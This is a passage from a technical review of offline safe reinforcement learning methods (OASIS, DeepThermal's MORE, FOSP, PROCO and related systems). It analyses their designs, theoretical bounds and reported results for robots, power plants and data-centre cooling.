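*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion before the policy is trained. A policy that stays close to flawed logs repeats their flaws, and the paper distinguishes two kinds of flawed dataset. A "tempting" dataset comes from policies that break the limit to earn more reward than the best safe policy, and it pulls the new policy towards violations. A "conservative" dataset has low rewards and low costs, and it pulls the new policy towards timid driving. Giving good trajectories more weight helped when the data covered all kinds of behaviour, but it worked poorly on a tempting dataset, which lacked the necessary examples.

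OASIS therefore generates new examples in three stages:

1. A diffusion model learns to generate sequences of 32 states, given their reward and cost returns. To produce new data, it starts from a logged state and uses classifier-free guidance towards a low cost, set according to the limit κ, and a high reward, chosen by looking at the range in the logs.
2. Three other networks, trained on the original logs, fill in the rest. An inverse dynamics model infers the action that would lead from each state to the next, and two more models predict the reward and cost of each step.
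3. BCQ-Lag trains a policy on the generated data.

The final policy is an ordinary network, so it avoids TREBI's slow denoising at run time. But it is trained for one cost limit, so a new limit requires new data and retraining the policy. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the generator took about 4 hours to train and the policy about 1.5 hours.

The inverse dynamics model is a weak point because it outputs an action for any pair of states, including pairs that no action connects. For example, if the generator moves the robot 30 centimetres sideways in one step, the inverse model still outputs a steering command, and BCQ-Lag learns that this command produces the jump.

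OASIS bounds how far the policy's cost return can exceed κ. The bound is 2c_max/(1 − γ) times a sum of errors from the generator, the inverse dynamics model and the policy's departure from the generated data, where c_max is the largest cost per step. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so a total error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2. The proof also assumes most of what OASIS has to achieve, which is that, for some choice of target returns, the generator closely matches the states that the best safe policy visits.

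#### Results on tempting data

The main experiment used six BulletSafetyGym tasks with tempting datasets, a cost limit of 20 and three training runs per method. The table gives normalised reward and normalised cost.

| Task | BCQ-Lag on the logs | BCQ-Lag on OASIS data | FISOR on the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.28 / 0.79 | 0.17 / 0.04 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.85 / 0.02 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
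| DroneRun | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.44 / 2.52 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.28 / 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.24 / 0.15 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.60 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.02 |

BCQ-Lag went from unsafe on all six tasks to safe on all six when only its training data was changed, to data generated by OASIS. It kept most of its reward on BallCircle and CarCircle but lost more than four fifths on DroneRun. OASIS was the only method that met the limit on every task. CPQ and COptiDICE each met it on two, and CDT on one. When the data came from a CVAE instead, whose output depended little on the requested returns, BCQ-Lag was safe on only one task.

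OASIS did not always have the highest reward among safe methods. On CarRun, CDT had a higher reward, 0.96, at a cost of 0.67. As with FOCAL and O3SRL, the spread across runs shows that some runs broke the limit, in this case on DroneRun (0.54) and CarCircle (0.59). Yao and colleagues describe OASIS as robust to the number of denoising rounds, and reward barely changed between 10, 20 and 40 rounds. Cost varied more. On BallRun, it was 0.16 with 10 rounds, 0.79 with 20 and 0.00 with 40.

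### When no logged drive is both safe and rewarding

Suppose that every careful drive in the logs is slow and every fast one is reckless. TREBI's formula only reweights trajectories that have nonzero probability under p. These include recombinations of drives that share a state, so TREBI can favour a combination that no driver completed. If the drives share no state, the formula selects the best of the slow drives. A trained diffusion model may still generate something faster, but TREBI's guarantee does not show that it would be safe.

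OASIS depends less on any single trajectory, because it generates 32-step pieces and relies on BCQ-Lag's critics to connect them. A few safe and rewarding pieces may be enough, since BCQ-Lag still learned a good policy on BallCircle from generated data less than 2% the size of the original dataset. But even the tempting datasets contained a few safe trajectories, so the experiments do not show what happens without any.

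If no piece of any logged drive combines high reward with low cost, OASIS has to condition its generator on a combination of returns that is missing from the training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAS* that return-conditioned methods can fail when given such unrealistic combinations. GAS instead estimates from the logs how much reward is achievable within a given cost, and uses that estimate as the target. This avoids unrealistic targets, but it cannot reveal a safe shortcut that no driver took. OASIS might generate such a shortcut, but the models that infer the shortcut's actions and costs are trained on the same logs, so they cannot reliably predict whether the robot could drive it safely.

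## DeepThermal: a learned simulator of coal-fired power plants

Unlike TREBI and OASIS, DeepThermal learns a dynamics model in the narrow sense. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe the system's use in four coal-fired power plants in China. As far as they know, it was the first offline reinforcement learning system deployed for critical control tasks in the real world.

### The task and the logs

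In a coal-fired unit, mills grind coal to powder, which enters the burner with air through 20 to 48 openings. Operators have to set the valves at these openings so that one large fireball forms in the middle and the coal burns completely. The heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine. Most modern units reach a combustion efficiency of 90% to 94%, but another 0.5% at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. Operators adjust 70 to 100 continuous controls, relying heavily on experience.

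Zhan and colleagues treat the problem as a CMDP. The reward gives combustion efficiency a weight of 0.8 and the reduction in nitrogen oxides a weight of 0.2. The safety constraints concern the load that the unit must supply, its internal pressure and its temperatures, and each has its own cost. The algorithm sums these costs, using weights that experts chose, and limits the discounted total.

The logs cover one to two years, because older records may no longer match worn or altered equipment. Zhan and colleagues started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. They merged sensors that measure similar things and controls that operate together, which left about 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 action variables. With one record every 20 to 30 seconds, the logs contain 1 to 2 million records. By comparison, D4RL often provides a million records for a simple simulated robot.

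Zhan and colleagues doubted that such logs alone would be enough to find the best strategy, partly because operators tend to stick to their habits. They used the simulator to supplement the data and to try settings that the operators had not tried.

### A simulator built along the plant's stages

The logs do not contain the plant's full state, since some parts are too hot for sensors. The simulator is therefore a recurrent network, with a hidden state that serves as its memory. It uses a common type of recurrent layer called LSTM (long short-term memory) and has three blocks, in the order in which the plant works:

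1. The grinding block takes the state and controls of the mills, along with outside conditions such as air temperature and the coal's chemistry. It predicts the mills' next state.
2. The burning block takes the burner's state and controls and the hidden state of the grinding block. It predicts the burner's next state.
3. The steam block takes the state and controls of the steam circuit and the hidden state of the burning block. It predicts the steam circuit's next state.

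The design builds in facts that the network would otherwise have to learn from the logs, such as that the mills affect the steam through the burner.

During training, the network reads 20 logged steps (7 to 10 minutes) and predicts the next 10 (3 to 5 minutes). To limit compounding errors, Zhan and colleagues replace some of the logged inputs with the network's own predictions, so it learns to continue from imperfect states. They also add noise to the inputs and gradually reduce it.

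They compared the simulator with four standard predictors:

| Model | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (a linear time-series model) | 0.305 | 0.266 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.197 | 0.265 |
| Feedforward network | 0.0205 | 0.0273 |
| Stacked LSTM | 0.00169 | 0.0250 |
| DeepThermal's simulator | 0.000654 | 0.00155 |

The simulator has the lowest error on both measures, but the two columns are inconsistent. Root mean square error can't be smaller than mean absolute error, yet the table reports a smaller value for it in every row except the first. Perhaps the first column gives mean squared errors. If so, the stacked LSTM's root mean square error is about 1.6 times the simulator's, while its mean absolute error is 16 times the simulator's.

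These errors are also averages, and most of a plant's operation is presumably routine. Zhan and colleagues don't separately report the errors for predicted costs or for settings that operators rarely used, though those errors matter more for safety.

### MORE: filtering the simulated steps

DeepThermal trains its policy with MORE (model-based offline reinforcement learning with restrictive exploration). MORE first trains the policy and critics on logged steps alone, which makes later training more stable. In each round after that, it draws a batch of logged steps, runs the current policy in the simulator for a few steps from each, and checks the simulated steps in two ways.

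The sensitivity check measures how much a prediction changes when its inputs change slightly. MORE adds small random noise to the state and action several times and computes the variance of the resulting predictions. If the variance is above a threshold, MORE discards the step. The threshold is a percentile of the variances computed the same way for the logged steps, so at the 70th percentile, 30% of the logged steps would fail the check.

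Sensitivity is only a rough guide to error. A network can give stable but wrong predictions far from the data, and an accurate prediction can be sensitive, for example near a pressure limit, where a tiny change determines whether the unit incurs a cost. Because the simulator predicts costs as well as states, the check may remove some of the simulated steps closest to a violation, which are especially useful for training the cost critic.

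The density check looks for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. A variational autoencoder trained on the logs gives each simulated pair a score p(s, a), which approximates the logarithm of its probability density in the data. A step that scores above a threshold p₀, again a percentile over the logs, keeps its predicted reward r. For any other step, MORE reduces the reward to

r / (1 + k(p₀ − p(s, a))).

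With k = 5, the value used in the benchmark tests, a step that scores 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward, and one that scores 1 below keeps a sixth. MOPO penalises every simulated step according to the model's uncertainty, whereas MORE leaves rewards unchanged where the data are dense. Zhan and colleagues assume that rewards are positive, which the formula requires because dividing a negative reward would bring it closer to zero and make the step more attractive.

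In MORE's published pseudocode, a rollout continues after a step fails the sensitivity check. MORE discards the failed step but starts the next one from the failed step's predicted state. If this next step passes the check, it enters the training data. MOReL instead ends a rollout at the first unknown state-action pair.

MORE then trains on a mixture of logged steps, simulated steps with full reward and simulated steps with reduced reward. It uses the lower of two reward critics' estimates to avoid overestimating the reward, but it has only one cost critic, because the lower of two cost estimates could understate the danger. Taking the higher of two would have been more cautious. MORE enforces the cost limit κ with a Lagrange multiplier λ, so the policy maximises Q_r − λ(Q_c − κ).

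### How the design treats cost

The density check lowers a simulated step's reward but leaves its predicted cost unchanged, so a high enough predicted reward can still outweigh the penalty for uncertainty. If the simulator fails to predict a dangerous rise in pressure at a valve setting that no operator has tried, λ has no effect, because the predicted cost it multiplies is zero.

A cost penalty like CAP's would instead count the uncertainty against the limit. MORE's sensitivity check does provide some protection, since it removes unstable predictions from the training data of both kinds of critic.

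Merging the constraints into one weighted sum causes a separate problem. Suppose pressure and temperature violations have equal weights and the limit on their sum is 10. A policy with a pressure violation of 2 and a temperature violation of 8 is acceptable, and so is one with a pressure violation of 9 and a temperature violation of 1. Better temperature control therefore allows worse pressure control. The designers also have to decide how serious each kind of violation is relative to the others. Separate limits, each with its own multiplier, would avoid this, but training would then have to balance several multipliers.

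### Before-and-after tests in the plants

DeepThermal recommended control settings to the plants' operators, who made any changes themselves. Its screen showed the current and recommended value of each control, with colours marking the larger differences.

Zhan and colleagues report before-and-after tests lasting 1 to 1.5 hours. At the Nanning plant, combustion efficiency rose from its starting value by at most 0.52 percentage points at a load of 270 megawatts, 0.31 at 290 and 0.48 at 310. Nitrogen oxide levels stayed fairly stable. Three tests at the Langfang plant in July 2020, one of which lasted about two hours, gave maximum gains of 0.65 percentage points at 200 megawatts (from 93.34% to 93.99%), 0.56 at 250 and 0.51 at 300.

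None of the tests had a control group, and reporting the maximum gain favours the system. If efficiency had not improved but only fluctuated randomly from minute to minute, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 readings would still have been about 0.46 points above the starting value on average. The actual size of the fluctuations is unclear, but other measurements suggest that combustion did improve. At Langfang, the exhaust gas cooled by 9.8°C in the 250-megawatt test, and the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38% in the 300-megawatt test.

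Even a real improvement might not have come from the policy. An operator who spends an hour adjusting the burner might raise efficiency without any advice, and the coal or the weather might change during the test. Alternating periods with and without advice, at the same load and with equally attentive operators, would help to separate the policy's effect from these other causes.

The tests also provide little evidence about whether the policy respects the constraints. Zhan and colleagues state that all four plants operated safely, but they report no cost returns. The operators could ignore any recommendation that looked dangerous, so the plants' safety can't be attributed to the policy alone.

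### Tests on simulated robots

Zhan and colleagues tested MORE with a cost constraint on only one benchmark dataset, the halfcheetah mixed data from D4RL. The cost of each step was the length of the action vector, which contains the torques that the policy applied to the robot's joints. MORE kept the discounted total cost below each limit tested (30, 40 and 50). At γ = 0.99, these limits correspond to average costs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 per step.

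This constraint is much easier to predict than a pressure limit, because the cost of a step depends only on the action. The dynamics model could mispredict the robot's motion and still assign every action the right cost. The data also contain a cost at almost every step, so the cost critic does not have to learn from rare accidents. Zhan and colleagues did not compare MORE with any other safe offline method, although they cite CPQ, which three of them had developed.

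Without a constraint, MORE had the highest score of the compared algorithms on two of six D4RL datasets. It did much better than MOPO on the walker2d medium data (3,649 points against 817) but slightly worse on the halfcheetah mixed data (5,790 against 6,313). The best thresholds varied between datasets, and on halfcheetah a looser sensitivity threshold helped with the mixed data, where the model generalised well, but hurt with the medium data.

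An independent test in *Beyond Static Datasets* (Agand and Chen, 2026) was less favourable. Agand and Chen reran an adapted MORE on the same three robots. On random data, it averaged 16.4, compared with 18.7 for ReBRAC, a model-free method. On medium and replay data, MORE scored 72.5 and ReBRAC 83.4. Agand and Chen also built their own algorithm around similar checks and removed the checks one at a time. Performance fell by 61% without the density check but by only 2% without the sensitivity check. This result may not fully apply to MORE, because their density check discards unfamiliar steps, whereas MORE only reduces the reward for those steps.

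### The later data-centre system

Members of the same group later built a controller for cooling server rooms and ran it for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). This system sends its commands directly to the equipment, setting the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units every five minutes.

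The logs contained only about 180,000 records for one room and 140,000 for the other, and the existing controllers had rarely varied their settings. The system learns a dynamics model from these logs but generates no rollouts. An encoder turns the state and action into latent codes z and w. One network, f, predicts how z will change over the next step, and another, g, predicts the change from the next state back to the current one. A step forward followed by a step back should return to the starting point, so training reduces the mismatch

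M = ‖f(z, w) + g(z + f(z, w), w)‖².

The critic uses the latent codes as its input, and the policy maximises

αQ(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖² − M(s, π(s)),

where a is the logged action and α sets the weight on reward. The second term keeps the policy close to the logs. The third discourages actions for which the forward and backward predictions disagree. Because the model supplies no simulated training data, its errors cannot compound over a rollout. However, a small mismatch does not prove that a prediction is right, since f and g can be wrong in matching ways.

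The reward includes a penalty for each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, and the system has no cost critic, cost limit or multiplier. With a threshold of 25°C, the penalty at temperature T is proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − 25)), which is 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. The penalty keeps shrinking below the threshold, which encourages the policy to stay well below it, but a large enough energy saving could still outweigh the penalty. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety under some conditions and suggest a dedicated safe offline method as future work.

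They observed no temperature violations. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under the existing PID controllers. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing runs in October and November, in which the policy controlled every unit, with two days in May. In a closer comparison, the policy ran for 14 days in June and the PID controllers ran for the following 14 days. The policy again used less energy, but both kept the cold aisles below 25°C, so this test does not show that the policy was safer.

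Zhan, Zhu and colleagues also built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could safely try other methods, including FISOR. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter threshold of 22°C. Their method never exceeded the threshold and, they report, had the best energy efficiency. CQL and another method used less energy but often exceeded the threshold, so the efficiency ranking seems to exclude methods that did so.

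Independent evidence from industry is limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the savings of 14% to 21% but does not repeat the experiment. It also notes that an earlier report of a 40% reduction in Google's cooling energy drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), concludes that evidence from deployments of learned cooling control lags behind the algorithms. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a deployment at a research factory and identifies reliance on simulated dynamics as an obstacle. It proposes offline learning to reduce that reliance but leaves it to future work.

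## FOSP: a world model for camera-guided robots

DeepThermal's simulator predicts sensor readings, each of which already describes part of the plant. A camera-guided robot receives a grid of pixels, most of which have nothing to do with its task. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a world model, which compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code instead of the next image. The method, short for "fine-tuning offline safe policy", first trains a policy from logs and then fine-tunes it as the robot practises in the real environment. Only the first stage is offline learning, and its policies are much less safe than the fine-tuned ones.

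### A simulator that works on codes

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built the world model that FOSP uses. They started from DreamerV3, an online algorithm that trains a policy inside a world model, and added costs. The model has four parts:

- An encoder turns the image, together with a memory of earlier steps, into a code of 48 variables with 48 possible values each.
- The latent dynamics consist of two networks. One updates the memory from the old memory, the code and the action. The other predicts the next code from the updated memory, without the next image.
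- A reward decoder and a cost decoder estimate the step's reward and cost from the memory and the code.
- An image decoder reconstructs the picture, which helps to train the encoder.

The robot needs the memory because a single image shows neither its speed nor a hazard that it has just passed.

Training minimises, over logged sequences,

−ln p(x) − ln p(r) − ln p(c) + D,

where p is the probability that a decoder assigns to the logged image x, reward r or cost c. The term D measures the mismatch between the encoder's code and the code that the dynamics predicted without the image. After training, a rollout needs no images. The policy chooses an action from the current code and memory, the dynamics predict the next code, and the decoders supply the reward and cost.

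If the code leaves out a hazard, the policy cannot avoid it. Training the cost decoder does little to make the encoder record a hazard that is still some way ahead, because the cost at that step is zero. Leaving the hazard out does increase the image decoder's reconstruction error, but only slightly if the hazard covers 20 of the image's 4,096 pixels. Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state greatly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce cost.

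Errors in the cost estimates also affect the choice of limit. The estimated cost return may be slightly above zero even in a completely safe state, so a planner with a limit of zero might reject every plan. Huang and colleagues set the limit to 2 for image tasks. For tasks with simple sensor readings, they compute the cost from the reconstructed readings instead of using the cost decoder, and can set the limit to zero.

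SafeDreamer learns online, so real costs can correct such errors, but not in FOSP's offline stage.

### Training the policy from logs

FOSP encodes logged sequences and starts a 15-step rollout from each encoded state. Its discount factor is 0.997, so if the reward is constant, about 96% of the discounted return comes from the critics' estimates.

The reward critic Q learns from a blend of simulated rewards and the estimates of a second network, V, which depends only on the state. V learns by expectile regression, as in FISOR, with τ = 0.8, so it settles near the value of the better actions. Cao and colleagues call this in-sample optimisation, but in their formulas the actions come from the policy's own rollouts, so the critics also train on actions that are not in the logs. A further loss term fits Q to logged rewards, because the world model may predict rewards badly early in training.

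The cost networks learn through the same regression. When applied to costs, it gives more weight to the more dangerous actions, which makes the cost estimate cautious. FISOR uses the reverse of this regression.

To weigh reward against cost, FOSP estimates u(s), the chance that the policy will violate the safety condition at some point from state s onwards:

u(s) ← max{v(s), 0.99·u(s′)},

where v(s) is 1 in a violation and 0 otherwise. The chance of staying safe is then 1 − u. Because of the factor 0.99, u understates distant danger. It is only about 0.5 when a certain violation is 69 steps away.

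The policy imitates each logged action with the weight

w = (1 − u)exp(10·A_r) + u·exp(−10·A_c),

where A_r and A_c are the action's advantages in reward and cost. Suppose that a fast action has A_r = 0.1 and A_c = 0.2, and a careful one has A_r = −0.1 and A_c = −0.2. When u = 0.1, the fast action gets a weight of 2.5 and the careful one 1.1. When u = 0.9, the weights are 0.4 and 6.7.

FISOR's feasibility-guided imitation switches between two objectives, whereas FOSP moves gradually from one to the other. The disadvantage of FOSP's approach is that an action's weight barely depends on its cost where u is low. With u = 0.1, an action with A_r = 0.3 gets a weight of at least 18, however high its cost. FISOR gives no weight to an action that leads from a feasible state to a violation. FOSP also adds a penalty for predicted cost, but in the published formula this penalty depends only on the state,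 so it is the same for every action in that state.

The policy imitates logged actions, so the world model influences it only through the critics and u. This limits model exploitation, which matters because FOSP's losses do not penalise model uncertainty. It also means the world model does little to help the policy learn a manoeuvre that is absent from the logged trajectories.

### Offline results: more reward at the same cost

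Cao and colleagues used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the robot sees only 64 × 64 colour images from its own viewpoint. For each task, they collected 600 trajectories, 200 each from a safe policy (SafeDreamer), an unsafe one (DreamerV3) and a random one. The table gives reward return and cost return, averaged over five training runs. The last row is computed from the rows above it.

| Task | FOSP, offline | SafeDreamer, offline | DreamerV3, offline | FOSP, fine-tuned |
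|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 / 1.4 | 12.7 / 1.5 | 17.4 / 82.3 | 21.5 / 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 / 9.5 | 8.9 / 10.2 | 15.1 / 167.7 | 18.1 / 2.1 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 / 18.1 | 1.3 / 17.8 | 2.3 / 30.9 | 13.2 / 0.1 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 3.6 / 8.6 | 9.5 / 367.1 | 13.5 / 0.23 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 0.7 | 16.7 / 231.0 | 14.5 / 0.07 |
| Average | 11.1 / 7.6 | 6.7 / 7.8 | 12.2 / 175.8 | 16.2 / 0.54 |

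Offline, FOSP earned about two thirds more reward than SafeDreamer at almost the same cost. Cao and colleagues credit FOSP with lower costs, but its cost was slightly higher than SafeDreamer's on PointPush1 and CarGoal2. SafeDreamer is a weak offline baseline because it was designed to learn from fresh experience and does not keep its policy close to the behavior in the logs. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, earned only about 10% more reward than FOSP at 23 times the cost.

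FOSP's average offline cost would count as safe on four of the five tasks under the limit of 10 that the model-free comparisons used for Safety-Gymnasium. The exception is PointPush1, where the box blocks the robot's view.

Cao and colleagues ran no model-free offline safe method on these tasks because, they say, such methods typically converge slowly and do poorly when they have only images. They cite the CDT and FISOR papers for this. Without such a baseline, the results do not show whether simulated rollouts help. Training FISOR on codes from FOSP's encoder would separate the benefit of the rollouts from that of compressing the images.

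### Fine-tuning in simulation and on a real arm

For online fine-tuning, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one beside it. Both policies propose an action at each step, and the algorithm picks one at random, with a higher probability for the action that has the better estimated balance of reward and cost. The preference is weak, because with the published formula and settings even a large difference in the estimates moves the probabilities only a few percentage points from 50%.

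After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, FOSP's average cost was 0.54, compared with 1.01 for a fine-tuned SafeDreamer. Much of the improvement came early. On PointPush1, cost fell from 18.1 to 1.2 within 20,000 steps. On PointGoal1, where the offline policy was already fairly safe, the robot took more risks at first, and cost rose from about 1.5 to 3.4 before falling to 0.3 by 100,000 steps.

Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a Franka robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They recorded 200 trajectories by steering the arm by hand, and the arm hit an obstacle in 50 of them. After offline training, they tested the arm on three unfamiliar tasks, one with differently shaped obstacles, one with a differently shaped target and one with more obstacles. The table shows the results of 20 trials per task.

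| Unfamiliar task | Success before fine-tuning | Success after | Collisions before fine-tuning | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 20% |

Across all three tasks, the number of trials with a collision fell from 32 of 60 to 14 of 60. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although 20 trials per task are too few to judge each task separately. The arm still hit something in almost a quarter of the trials after fine-tuning, and the reported collision rate during fine-tuning was 40% to 45%. Such collisions may be acceptable for an arm moving among small blocks, but not for the wheeled robot.

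Fine-tuning also works less well when the scene looks different. Cao and colleagues moved a policy trained on PointGoal1 to a version of the task with the same objective but different-looking hazards and goals. The robot struggled because it did not recognise them.

### A test by other researchers

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared FOSP on images with two model-free methods, behaviour cloning and CQL, neither of which has a cost limit. The comparison used a driving simulator that shows the road from above, with data collected by trained DreamerV3 drivers. On average over six groups of tasks, the car reached its destination in 13% of drives with FOSP, 18% with behaviour cloning and 31% with CQL. The average costs were 12.9, 11.9 and 15.2 respectively.

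FOSP thus reached the destination less often than simple imitation and had a slightly higher cost, but it earned more reward in all six groups. The costs are hard to compare because leaving the road ends the episode, so no further cost accumulates. FOSP's poor results could partly reflect its tuning, since Cao and colleagues report that it was sensitive to the learning rate on the real robot arm.

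Qu and colleagues built their own system, VLM-SAFE, on a similar world model with the same kind of value losses. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, rates the safety of each logged scene from 0 to 1. The world model learns to predict this rating, and the policy imitates high-reward actions less strongly in scenes with low ratings. VLM-SAFE had the highest reward in five of the six groups, but its average cost was almost the same as behaviour cloning's.

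The rating multiplies the weights of all actions in a scene by the same factor, so it does not change which action gets the highest weight. The rating was also least reliable for the most dangerous scenes. The vision-language model sometimes gave a high rating when a collision was imminent or had already happened, so Qu and colleagues capped the rating for such scenes at 0.4. They attribute the errors partly to the model's limited abilities and partly to the data, because expert drivers rarely crash and the few recorded crashes were unusual.

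### When the logs are too safe

Cao and colleagues trained FOSP on PointGoal2 with five ratios of safe to unsafe trajectories to test how the mix affects it. With only safe trajectories, the policy earned high rewards but often violated the constraint. Training on only unsafe ones made it overcautious, with low rewards and low costs.

Cao and colleagues blame the world model's cost predictions. If the logs contain only safe driving, the model predicts a cost of zero everywhere, as a model-free cost critic would. If the logs contain only unsafe driving, simulated trajectories run into so many hazards that the policy learns to avoid the task. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the policies' behaviour and do not report the cost decoder's errors.

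This result is the opposite of what Yao and colleagues describe for OASIS, where policies learn the reckless or timid behavior recorded in their logs. Imitation alone would have the same effect on FOSP, so the opposite result suggests that errors in predicted cost had more influence than imitation.

Policies trained on 900 trajectories were also better and safer than those trained on 300, though the gains shrank as the dataset grew. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FOSP needs a large, balanced dataset, which is a problem in safety-critical settings. Adding random trajectories to the safe ones made the offline policy safer, presumably because a robot that moves at random runs into hazards. Collecting such data with the wheeled robot would mean letting it run into hazards too.

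## PROCO: simulating violations that the data lack

FOSP often violated the constraint when its logs contained only safe driving, and it needed recordings of less careful driving to become safer. PROCO (model-based proactive cost generation), which Xue and colleagues published in May 2026, instead simulates violations in a dynamics model. These simulations are useful only if they are labeled as violations. The logs contain no examples from which to learn the labels, so PROCO uses a language model to turn a written description of what is unsafe into a cost function.

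### Logs without accidents

Most safe offline methods assume that the dataset includes safety violations. Zheng et al. and Keswani et al. both define the dataset as containing safe and unsafe trajectories. If the data contain no violations, their learned critics classify every state as safe.

That includes states that are safe but infeasible, such as those recorded just before someone stops a robot to prevent a collision. Nothing in such logs trains a policy to avoid these states, and nobody will be there to stop the robot when the policy runs alone.

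PROCO aims to enforce a hard safety constraint. It needs logs without violations and a text description of the constraint. If unsafe samples exist, it can also use up to 100 of them to check the cost function.

*SafeMIL* (2025) addresses a lack of labels instead. It learns from a few trajectories that people have marked as bad and a large unlabelled collection, without knowing the reward or cost of any step. The unlabelled collection also includes violations, so this approach suits logs in which accidents are present but unmarked.

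### A strict cost function from a text description

PROCO prompts the language model to write a short program that outputs 1 if an observation violates the constraint or comes close to violating it, and 0 otherwise. The prompt describes the constraint and explains each number in the robot's observation.

PROCO then checks that the program flags all of the available unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the logged states, all of which were in fact safe. If the program fails either check, PROCO reports the result to the language model and asks for a new version, up to ten times. If no version passes, PROCO keeps the one that flags the most unsafe samples and comes closest to the 10% to 30% range on the logged states.

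In the Push2 task, a robot violates the constraint if it comes within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touches a pillar. The language model's first program used distances of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and it flagged only 2% of the safe states. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. PROCO uses the third program, which has distances of 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

The check on unsafe samples matters when the observation does not fully show the violation. A two-legged walking robot must keep its speed below 2.34, but its observation contains only the speed at the end of each step, which can be lower than the speed during the step. A program with a 5% safety margin missed 2 of the 100 unsafe samples, and one with a 10% margin missed 1. The language model then widened the margin to 15%.

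The target of 10% to 30% produces a wider margin around the same hazard when the logs come from cautious drivers than when they come from reckless ones. Suppose that cautious drivers spent 95% of their time more than 2 metres from any hazard. To flag at least 10% of their states, the program would have to treat some positions more than 2 metres away as unsafe.

Xue and colleagues point out that a human expert could write the program instead. Either way, the observation must contain the information needed to identify a violation. PROCO also cannot work from camera images, because vision-language models do not yet write accurate enough cost functions for images and would be too expensive to run on every sample.

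### Keeping only the rollouts that go wrong

With the cost function ready, PROCO works as follows:

1. It trains seven networks on the logs to predict the next state, then keeps the five that predict best on a fifth of the data held back for testing.
2. It relabels every logged state with the strict cost function.
3. At intervals during training, it draws 50,000 logged states. In each, it takes the action that the current policy proposes, adds a little random noise and lets one of the five networks, chosen at random, predict the next state. It does this ten times over.
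4. It labels a simulated sample unsafe if any of the five networks predicts an unsafe next state, and it discards every rollout without a violation.
5. It trains the feasibility critic on the logged steps and the remaining simulated ones.
6. It trains the reward critic and the policy on logged steps alone.

The algorithm allows rollouts of any length, but the main experiments use a single step.

The last item excludes simulated rewards, so the policy cannot exploit rewards that exist only in the model. The simulated steps affect only the feasibility critic, which is then used to identify safe logged actions when training the policy. If the model predicts a violation that would not really occur, the policy loses some reward, and if it misses a real one, policy training has about as little safety information as it would have had without PROCO.

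Discarding the harmless rollouts biases the critic towards judging states infeasible. Suppose a logged state has one logged action, which is safe (Q_h = −1), and nine of ten simulated actions there are also safe. PROCO keeps only the tenth, which is unsafe (Q_h ≈ 25). With FISOR's regression and τ = 0.9, one safe and one unsafe action give V_h ≈ 1.6, so the state counts as infeasible and the policy is no longer trained to maximise reward there. If PROCO kept all ten simulated actions, V_h would be about −0.7 and the state would count as feasible.

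### The conservative feasible Bellman operator

FISOR's update uses the next state from the logs. A simulated step has five candidates for the next state, one from each network, and PROCO uses the most dangerous:

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), max V_h(s′)},

where the inner maximum runs over the five predictions s′. Suppose that four networks predict that the robot will pass a post safely (V_h = −1) and one predicts that it will end up in an infeasible state (V_h = 3). The average is −0.2, which would count as feasible, but the maximum is 3, so PROCO treats the action as unsafe. Disagreement between the networks can thus raise the predicted danger directly, whereas DeepThermal lowers the reward of unfamiliar steps and FOSP does not penalise model uncertainty at all.

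Xue and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge and that the result is never lower than the value any single network would give. They also prove that PROCO recognises every infeasible state if γ is close enough to 1 and two assumptions hold:

- There is a number of steps H* within which every infeasible state leads to a violation, whatever the robot does.
- The ensemble is calibrated, meaning that for every state and action the true dynamics are among its predictions.

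The proof relies on following every network's prediction at every step, so that one of the resulting branches must match reality. With five networks and a violation 20 steps away, there are about 95 trillion branches, and PROCO's one-step rollouts cover almost none of them.

Calibration is also a strong assumption. Five networks rarely include one that is exactly right, and they can share the same errors. They are most likely to be wrong near a violation, because the logs contain no violations. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that exact accuracy is rare in practice, so they prove a weaker result that allows for model error.

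### Why a stricter cost function shortens the rollout

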